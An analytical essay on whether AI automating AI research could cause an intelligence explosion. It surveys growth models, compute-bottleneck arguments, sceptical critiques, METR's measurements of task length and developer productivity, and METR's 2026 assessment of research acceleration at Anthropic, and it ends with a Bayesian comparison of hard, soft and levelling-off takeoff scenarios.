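Better software therefore supplies more researchers but leaves them with harder problems. The returns to research, r = λ/β, show which effect on progress is stronger. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

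Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. Suppose the research effort on some kind of software grows at a steady rate, and the software also improves at a steady rate. For the software's rate to stay steady, R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so A has to double λ/β times whenever R doubles. This means r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the research effort. If effort doubles once a year and the software doubles 1.2 times a year, r is 1.2.

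The claim that machines will improve machines ever faster thus becomes a claim about a ratio, and the history of research can count for or against it. Good's argument holds only if the ratio is high enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies to Good that an explosion may not follow even if AI can do all the research, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly or the process may hit a bottleneck.

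r is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's k because both have a threshold at 1. A reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, whereas an r above 1 in the growth model makes each doubling quicker than the last.

### Two cases

In an example with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the first doubling of A after AI takes over the research takes 12 months. Doubling the AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, but the rate is also halved because the remaining problems are harder. The growth rate is therefore 15 per cent higher, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. Because each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, the infinite series of doublings takes a finite time, about 93 months. At that point the model diverges, meaning that A goes to infinity.

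If λ = 0.8, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by only 1.74, and the harder problems then halve it. The growth rate so falls by 13 per cent, and the next two doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months.

| Months since AI took over | Level of A if r = 0.8 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 6.3 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 60 | 16 | 32 | 183 |
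| 90 | 42 | 181 | 48 million |

After two years the outer columns differ by about a fifth, much less than the disagreement among researchers about how fast AI software is improving now. It would be very hard to tell from the level of A alone which column describes the real world.

In the model, software keeps improving without limit even when r = 0.8, and it is 42 times better after seven and a half years. A sceptic who expects progress to level off completely is therefore making a stronger claim than that r is below 1.

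The value of r also does not determine the pace of growth. Most modellers assume that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75, r is still 1.2, but the doublings shorten more slowly and the model diverges after about ten years instead of just under eight.

### When compute runs short

Epoch AI warns that this simple model overstates the case for a runaway if progress also depends on experiments that need as much compute as before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore adds experimental compute to research labour as a second input. The outcome then also depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

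If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough to keep the threshold at r = 1. This may be possible because careful researchers can get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments.

If σ is exactly 1, each input has a fixed weight. If the weights are equal, doubling the AI workforce on the same chips raises total research effort by only about 41 per cent, and a λ of 1.2 works like a λ of 0.6. Growth then slows in a case that was explosive in the simple model, and r would have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up.

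If σ is below 1, adding labour to a fixed amount of compute can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Suppose σ = 0.5, the weights are equal, and one unit of labour and one of compute produce one unit of research effort. Ten units of labour with the same compute then produce 1.8 units, and a million produce just under 2. Once effort stops rising, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last if β = 1. An explosion would then be possible only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

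Loosemore and Goertzel's answer about slow experiments amounts to claiming that σ is above 1. They gave no value for σ, and the data so far do not determine one. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ are above or below 1 depending on whether they count total compute or the number of experiments it allows on models close in size to the largest.

Compute can grow too, because better AI can earn money that pays for more chips, which produce better AI. In the example with equal weights, if the compute for experiments doubled whenever software did, research effort would also double and λ would return to 1.2. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software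 research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. But making and running chips requires factories and power stations, so a loop that depends on more chips is likely to be slower than one that needs only software. A sceptic about the software loop could accept this result and still expect the transition to take years.

### More researchers or better ones

The standard model counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this has the implausible implication that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

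Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Software progress raises both efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on the tasks AI can already perform, and capability, the share of tasks AI can perform. Each has its own returns, and the outcome depends on the lower of the two. If the returns are 1.5 for efficiency and 0.7 for capability, growth eventually slows, because a vast AI workforce has to wait for people to finish the tasks that only people can do. If the figures are reversed, growth also slows, because AI can do nearly every task but there are too few copies to do all the work. Averaging the two returns would give a figure above 1 in both cases and wrongly predict that growth doesn't slow.

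This makes an explosion harder to achieve, but it makes the claim easier to test, because researchers can measure how fast AI is taking over research tasks before it has taken over all of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of compute could prevent the explosion even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

The standard model also leaves out improvements in the quality of intelligence, which is a more serious gap for Good's argument. A measures how efficiently AI can do research of roughly human quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes the result as a "labour explosion", an enormous number of capable workers, none of them assumed to be cleverer than a person. Yudkowsky thought that better-designed minds would matter much more than additional ones. If he was right, an r below 1 would not rule out an intelligence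 explosion, because machines might still improve in quality. An r above 1 wouldn't show that AI would surpass human intelligence either, although millions of tireless researchers would presumably be good at working out how to build AI that did.

### Similar curves from different causes

People have modelled many processes besides AI research in this way. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) collected models from economics, demography, urban studies and computer science, and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, whatever is growing.

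In the economist Michael Kremer's model, a larger population has more ideas, the ideas raise food production, and the extra food supports a larger population. The population's growth rate is then proportional to the square of its size, so the population reaches infinity at a finite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff obtained a similar curve in 1985 from a community of human and machine researchers who make computing cheaper, which lets the same budget buy more machine researchers. With one unit of spending a year, his model reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that, it takes a little over 21 years, so cutting funding by 99% only postpones the date. A model of cities also reaches infinity because larger cities produce more per person, though the scientists who proposed it expected resources to run out first.

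Hanson's model produces very fast growth without any such divergence. Once machines that can replace skilled workers become cheap enough to copy in large numbers, the economy goes from doubling every decade or two to doubling in months, then keeps growing at the new rate. During the changeover, an observer would see growth speed up much as it does when r is above 1, but the cause would be a single switch from people to machines, and the acceleration would end when the switch was complete.

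The same data can also support opposite curves. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. The curve put the present about halfway up, which implied that change would slow down. Ray Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Similarly, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to population growth, while Hanson found that a series of three exponential eras (hunting, farming and industry) fitted the history of the world economy better than a hyperbola did.

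Sandberg warned that recent events look more important than old ones, and that people who expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one. But he also noted that economists often choose equations that exclude explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. A forecaster who cites such a model as evidence against an explosion is citing the modeller's assumption.

Despite this variety, Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky set out to fill this gap. Newer models of AI research have only partly filled it, since they mostly describe the falling cost of research rather than increases in the intelligence of those doing it.

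### What happens before infinity

Sandberg compared the infinity in these models to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. In the case with r = 1.2, something must intervene before the 93rd month, but the equation doesn't show what or when. By about the 85th month, software in that case is some 260,000 times better than at the start, and the next doubling takes a month. Infinitely many doublings then follow in the remaining eight months. If each new AI system takes at least a month to build and test, only seven or eight generations fit into that time, and a finite gain from each cannot add up to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves more generally that growth can keep accelerating with a fixed time between generations, but can diverge only if that time shrinks towards zero.

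The outcome depends on the ceiling on software improvement at least as much as on the minimum time between generations. If software could improve only a hundredfold, it would reach that limit in about 56 months with r = 1.2, compared with about 80 months if it doubled every year. Reaching the limit two years sooner and then stopping would hardly fit Good's description of an explosion, so a forecast needs an estimate of how much improvement is possible as well as a value of r.

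The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of software than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that fade. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 99% reduces the total by just under half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Human population growth is a real example of a loop that weakened. It fitted Kremer's kind of curve well until about 1970, then began to slow because people chose to have fewer children, even though they could have fed more.

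The choice of equation can matter more than the measurements. Sandberg describes two of Moravec's models that are nearly the same. If X is the amount of knowledge, its growth rate is 1 + log X in one model and 1 + (log X)² in the other. The two rates are equal when X is 1 and when X is about 2.7. Yet knowledge stays finite at every date in the first model and reaches infinity in the second. Measurements over a limited range can't fully exclude either equation. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence that progress is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence about where the acceleration will end.

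Even a good estimate of r may not show what caused the progress. Software improved while laboratories were hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Suppose both inputs doubled every year and software doubled 1.2 times a year. If the researchers caused all of the progress, r is 1.2 and automating their work would start a runaway. If the chips caused half of it, extra researchers on the same chips would have returns of only 0.6. The historical record would be the same in both cases. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that targeted experiments are the best way forward. The comparison of laboratory teams that would test Loosemore and Goertzel's answer about slow experiments would also distinguish these cases.

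## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

In the growth models, the prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on quantities that researchers have to measure, such as r and σ. David Thorstad made the fullest case that the measurements will not support the prediction, drawing mostly on evidence from computer hardware and other industries. Researchers have since begun to measure AI development, and in 2026 one laboratory let outsiders examine how much its own work had sped up.

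### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence.

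His main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up the same pace.

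He also expects bottlenecks, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and one process that is hard to speed up can delay all the others. Hardware faces physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips already overheat if too much energy passes through them.

Finally, Thorstad argues that better hardware brings disappointing gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

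The chip example is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research increased eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. So r is about 5, far above the threshold of 1, in the field that Thorstad treats as a prime example of declining productivity. He notes that declining productivity is a claim about what a *fixed* amount of research achieves, and in an intelligence explosion better AI would keep increasing that amount. An r of 5 doesn't mean that runaway progress in chips is imminent, since each generation of chips needs new factories.

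Physical limits guarantee that growth stops somewhere, but a limit a million times above the current level would come too late to prevent an explosion. The argument about performance has the same weakness as the one from chess ratings, because whether improvement looks linear depends on the unit used to measure it. Thorstad anticipates this objection and invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has improved exponentially, which he thought nobody had yet done.

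### A weaker hypothesis

In a reply to Thorstad and other recent sceptics, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish two versions of the singularity hypothesis. The strong version requires the kind of growth that Thorstad disputes, while the weak version requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the sceptics' objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but a short burst of important change credible.

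This is a sensible answer for anyone who has to prepare for the change. But accepting it means giving up much of Good's claim, since a few years of fast progress followed by a slowdown would confirm the weak version and leave human intelligence less far behind than he expected.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with a growth model and estimates of r. Their model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the effective computing power available to run them. One objection is that copies of a single system share the same blind spots, whereas new recruits bring different ideas. Kirk-Giannini replies that copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a laboratory that keeps hiring engineers instead has to settle for less able ones. This argument is persuasive for ten copies of Ava, but nobody has any evidence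 that it holds for a million.

### How firm are the estimates of r?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson rely on estimates of r from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who compared the growth of research effort with the improvement of several kinds of software. One kind was linear programming software, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The simple ratio of growth rates gives an r of about 1.5 for this software. Erdil and colleagues' fuller statistical model, which allows for random ups and downs in progress, gives a median of about 1.08.

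Both figures are above 1, but they imply very different timescales. In the standard model with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, an r of 1.5 makes each doubling 29 per cent shorter than the last, and the model diverges after 41 months. With an r of 1.08, each doubling is only 5 per cent shorter, and the model takes more than 18 years to diverge. Kirk-Giannini prefers the simple ratio because it depends less on a choice of model. The fuller model makes better use of the data if its assumptions are right, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

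The ranges are also wide. One of the 90 per cent intervals that the reply quotes runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so the data cannot exclude a loop that slows down. Linear programming is not the same thing as AI, either. The estimates show that values of r above 1 are fairly normal in software, which answers Thorstad's charge that the growth would be extraordinary. But r may not be above 1 for the AI systems an explosion would depend on.

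### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the ease with which labour can replace compute, using about a decade of data on four leading laboratories. Some of their estimates were above 1 and others were below it.

The disagreement comes from whether one counts calculations or experiments on models of nearly the largest size. Economists often infer σ from how buyers respond to prices. If buyers switch heavily to an input that has become cheaper, economists conclude that it is a good substitute for the other. Calculations have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories have bought far more of them per researcher, which suggests a σ above 1. But the largest models have grown, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size has become more expensive. Laboratories did not respond by replacing those experiments with staff, which suggests a σ below 1.

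Which count is right depends on whether lessons learned from small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a laboratory can run thousands of small experiments and total compute is the relevant quantity; otherwise, it has to test ideas at nearly full size. Data from four laboratories are not enough to settle this, and most of the newer calculations assume that σ is 1.

### The length of tasks

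METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has produced the best-known candidate for the measure that Thorstad asked for. It compares how often an AI system completes tasks, mostly in software, with how long those tasks take people. It then fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system would be expected to succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that a stricter figure, the task length at which the system succeeds four times out of five, comes from the same curve and is always much shorter.

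Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that, as of August 2025, this task length had historically doubled about every 210 days, or slightly more than tripled each year. Whitfill and colleagues found that compute had grown three- to fourfold a year over the long run. Task length therefore grew about as fast as compute, whereas Thorstad's argument would suggest that it grew far more slowly. Thorstad could still deny that an eight-hour task takes sixteen times as much intelligence as a half-hour one, and nobody has shown that it does.

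Greenblatt also found that the doubling time had shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An explosion requires this kind of acceleration, but AI doing AI research is probably not the main cause here. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration in task length to October 2024, and a 90 per cent acceleration in its index of AI capabilities to April of that year. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People devised that method, and a single good idea can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

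The measure has also become harder to use. Many of its tasks were too short for recent systems, so in January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That is still a small number for measuring systems that can handle a day's work. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which many research problems lack.

### Trials and surveys of developers

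A system that completes long tasks in a test may not make anyone's work faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source software developers to find out whether AI sped up their work. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and the AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date. The lasting result is the gap of 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened, which is a reason to distrust later surveys.

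In a second trial, in late 2025, METR found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because the developers who found AI most useful were the least willing to take part and risk having to work without it. This kind of trial needs a group that works without AI, which becomes harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful. METR (2026) has since looked for better ways to assess how much AI research is accelerating.

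In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. These can differ because a researcher might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but never have thought the chart worth a week's work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

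Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### From code to research

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code and leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, because a laboratory can produce more code without learning more.

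Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the increase in research output from the increase in merged code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work have equal weight with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, then their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

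Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily coding can replace other work, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. If coding can't replace other work well, researchers will spend less time on it, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times the code. If it can replace other work easily, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

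The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written almost twice as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If that held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would be only about 4.4 times as much after adjusting for the extra lines, and the estimate would fall to about 2. Researchers may also write code they hardly need because writing it has become easy and fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

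When researchers get 2.5 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-times speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, researchers also need compute for experiments, and progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software.

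METR took a more direct approach by having AI and people compete at research. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and counted the cost of labour, AI and experiments in dollars. People spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in training speed. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR's earlier tests found that AI agents often beat people at cheap, simple tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. If the same is true of research inside laboratories, figures for short coding tasks will make AI seem closer to replacing researchers than it is.

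### One laboratory's speed-up

The most important measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

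METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in the later period on well-specified tasks. The earlier period already includes most of the rise of reasoning models, so the acceleration does not simply reflect that rise.

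METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. This matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, expects AI to transform the world soon, but less than three months earlier their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

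| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AI's contribution, according to Lifland and colleagues | 1.7 |

The drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress hard to measure.

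I find the evidence for *some* acceleration strong, since every analysis in the table gives a figure above 1.

 The size is much less certain, and the difference matters, because ordinary luck could explain 1.1 far more easily than 1.9.

If AI has almost doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to account for the whole acceleration. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary gain today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

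The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain. That figure also relies on an assumed σ of 1. The staff's figure is the kind of self-report that proved very unreliable in 2025.

A doubled pace also isn't enough to tell whether r is above 1. Suppose AI multiplied a laboratory's research labour by ten and then never got better at research. Under Cotra's assumptions, software would at first improve about 3.2 times as fast. But if β = 1, progress would slow towards its old rate as software approached a level 3.2 times its old trend. During the first year this could look much like the beginning of a runaway. A single point on a curve is weak evidence about the rest of it, and Thorstad made a similar point against Chalmers, who had cited the gap between Alan Turing and an average person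 as evidence of large returns to design ability.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025. But laboratories also use compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

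He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Someone who saw only that researchers were working faster and that progress was four times as fast could easily credit AI with the whole gain.

Whether to attribute the extra compute to AI depends on the claim being tested. If the company bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause, and the purchase is part of the economic loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled. The purchase is not evidence for a software-only runaway, which would have to happen on the chips a laboratory already has. The two processes are hard to separate in historical data because laboratories have nearly always added researchers and chips at the same time.

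### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear directly on r and σ, as well as METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have read it differently.

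Data on public models alone can also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they fit a single jump in progress, with the release of Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The data on unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Outsiders therefore lack the data they most need to tell a single jump from steady acceleration. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting straight lines, lines with a bend and several kinds of accelerating curve, but no choice of curve can make up for missing data on unreleased models.

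In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

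A company may have reasons to report figures that are too high or too low. Investors like to hear that research is accelerating, while a figure just below a safety threshold avoids difficult questions. METR is more independent, but it needs a laboratory's permission to look inside, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future. It examined one company over one year, and nobody outside can repeat the analysis with the same data.

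## Which observations would tell the scenarios apart, and how early?

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and AI probably caused a good part of that. Whether this is evidence that an intelligence explosion has started depends on what else could have produced the same figures. The most useful observations are likely in one scenario, unlikely in the others, and available well before the outcome.

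### What each scenario leads one to expect

| Observation | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive doubling times of AI ability | Ordinary until the last days, then hours or less | Shorten over several years | Lengthen in the end, but may shorten first |
| Progress with compute held fixed | Ordinary, then enormous within days | Speeds up as AI takes over more of the research | Slows as ideas become harder to find |
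| Research done without humans | A limited share, then suddenly all of it | A share that rises year by year | A share that stops rising, or full automation followed by a slowdown |
| World economic growth | Ordinary until the takeoff | Climbs far above its usual rate over some years | At most a temporary boost |

Before a hard takeoff begins, the world looks ordinary, and a world where progress is going to level off can look much the same. Only a soft takeoff has a distinctive early pattern. A transition lasting a few months would show a similar pattern but leave less time to measure it.

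Laboratories can already measure doubling times and progress on fixed compute. The share of research done without humans is harder to interpret, because a fully automated laboratory might speed up or slow down. A change in world economic growth, which is usually about 3 per cent a year, would probably appear last, because even very capable AI would take time to spread through factories and hospitals.

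### A worked update

In this example, an observer starts by giving hard takeoff a probability of 0.2, soft takeoff 0.5 and levelling off 0.3. AI ability then doubles three times, each time faster than the last. The table shows an assumed likelihood of this observation under each scenario.

| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
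| Soft takeoff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Levelling off | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.39, gives the posterior. The acceleration makes a soft takeoff much more probable and a hard takeoff slightly less probable. Early acceleration favours hard takeoff over levelling off by 3 to 1, but it favours soft takeoff over hard takeoff by 2 to 1.

The likelihoods are illustrative, but the 0.1 can be roughly checked. If doubling times only fluctuated around a steady average, three in a row would come in descending order one time in six, because three different numbers have six possible orders. Replacing 0.1 with one-sixth would raise the final probability of levelling off from 0.08 to 0.12.

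### The scenario without warning

In a quiet year, AI improves at its usual pace and doubling times do not shorten. This example assumes that such a year has a probability of 0.6 under hard takeoff, 0.2 under soft takeoff and 0.6 under levelling off. Starting again from the original priors, the posteriors after one quiet year are 0.30 for hard takeoff, 0.25 for soft takeoff and 0.45 for levelling off. After a second, they are 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54.

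The quiet years have made hard takeoff more probable because they have made soft takeoff less probable. The odds of hard takeoff against levelling off are still 2 to 3, and more quiet years will not change them.

A quiet year is slightly less likely under a hard takeoff than under levelling off, because the takeoff might have arrived during that year. If a hard takeoff had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, ten quiet years would cut its odds against levelling off by about 40 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, they would cut the odds by only about a tenth. Quiet years are therefore poor evidence for either side, and a hard takeoff, the scenario with the least warning, is the hardest to test beforehand.

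### One jump or many?

Greenblatt's doubling times for task length fell from about 210 days to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks like the observation in the worked update. They also seem fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. One kind of systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The fall from 185 days to 135 is 27 per cent, probably too large to come from the choice of analysis.

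But a single jump could produce all three figures. If the doubling time had stayed at 210 days until October 2024, Epoch AI's date for the acceleration, and then dropped at once to 135, it would have averaged 184 days over 2024 as a whole. One good idea, such as reasoning models, therefore fits the figures about as well as a feedback loop does, so the likelihood of these figures under levelling off should be much higher than 0.1. If it were 0.4, the probability of levelling off would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25.

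The same doubt applies to the acceleration at Anthropic. METR's earlier period already included most of the rise of reasoning models, so they seemed not to be the cause of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later challenged this inference in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement about doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic's. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

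The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If there was a single jump, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly where it is. If AI's contribution is compounding, the pace should keep rising, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. A defender of compounding who accepts that extrapolation will be wrong if superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time.

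A milder acceleration would take longer to detect. Suppose a quantity doubles in 135 days and each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, as in the growth model with r = 1.2 and β = 1. The first three doublings take 135, 118 and 102 days, about a year in all. By then the quantity is only about 30 per cent higher than if the doubling time had stayed constant, which an observer could easily miss. After two years it is about ten times the constant-rate figure. Observers might therefore suspect a soft takeoff after one year of clean data and be fairly sure after two.

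### Progress with compute held fixed

Even a clear acceleration would not show that AI progress could keep speeding up on the chips a laboratory already has. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's work at Anthropic is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

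He divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, even though compute for experiments is limited.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he used to. On the second, he argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute stopping it. That rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which some economists hold. A shortage could still hold progress back later, which he always found more plausible. He considers the third link a little stronger than before, because some recent gains, such as those from training models to reason, came more easily than expected.

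He adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third link instead, since something must have made progress faster. This is true, but one unusually productive idea is weak evidence that the next ones will be equally productive.

Davidson also expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that. If the pace kept climbing well beyond threefold while compute grew no faster than before, that would therefore be much better evidence for an explosion than a doubled pace.

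### Past jumps and hidden thresholds

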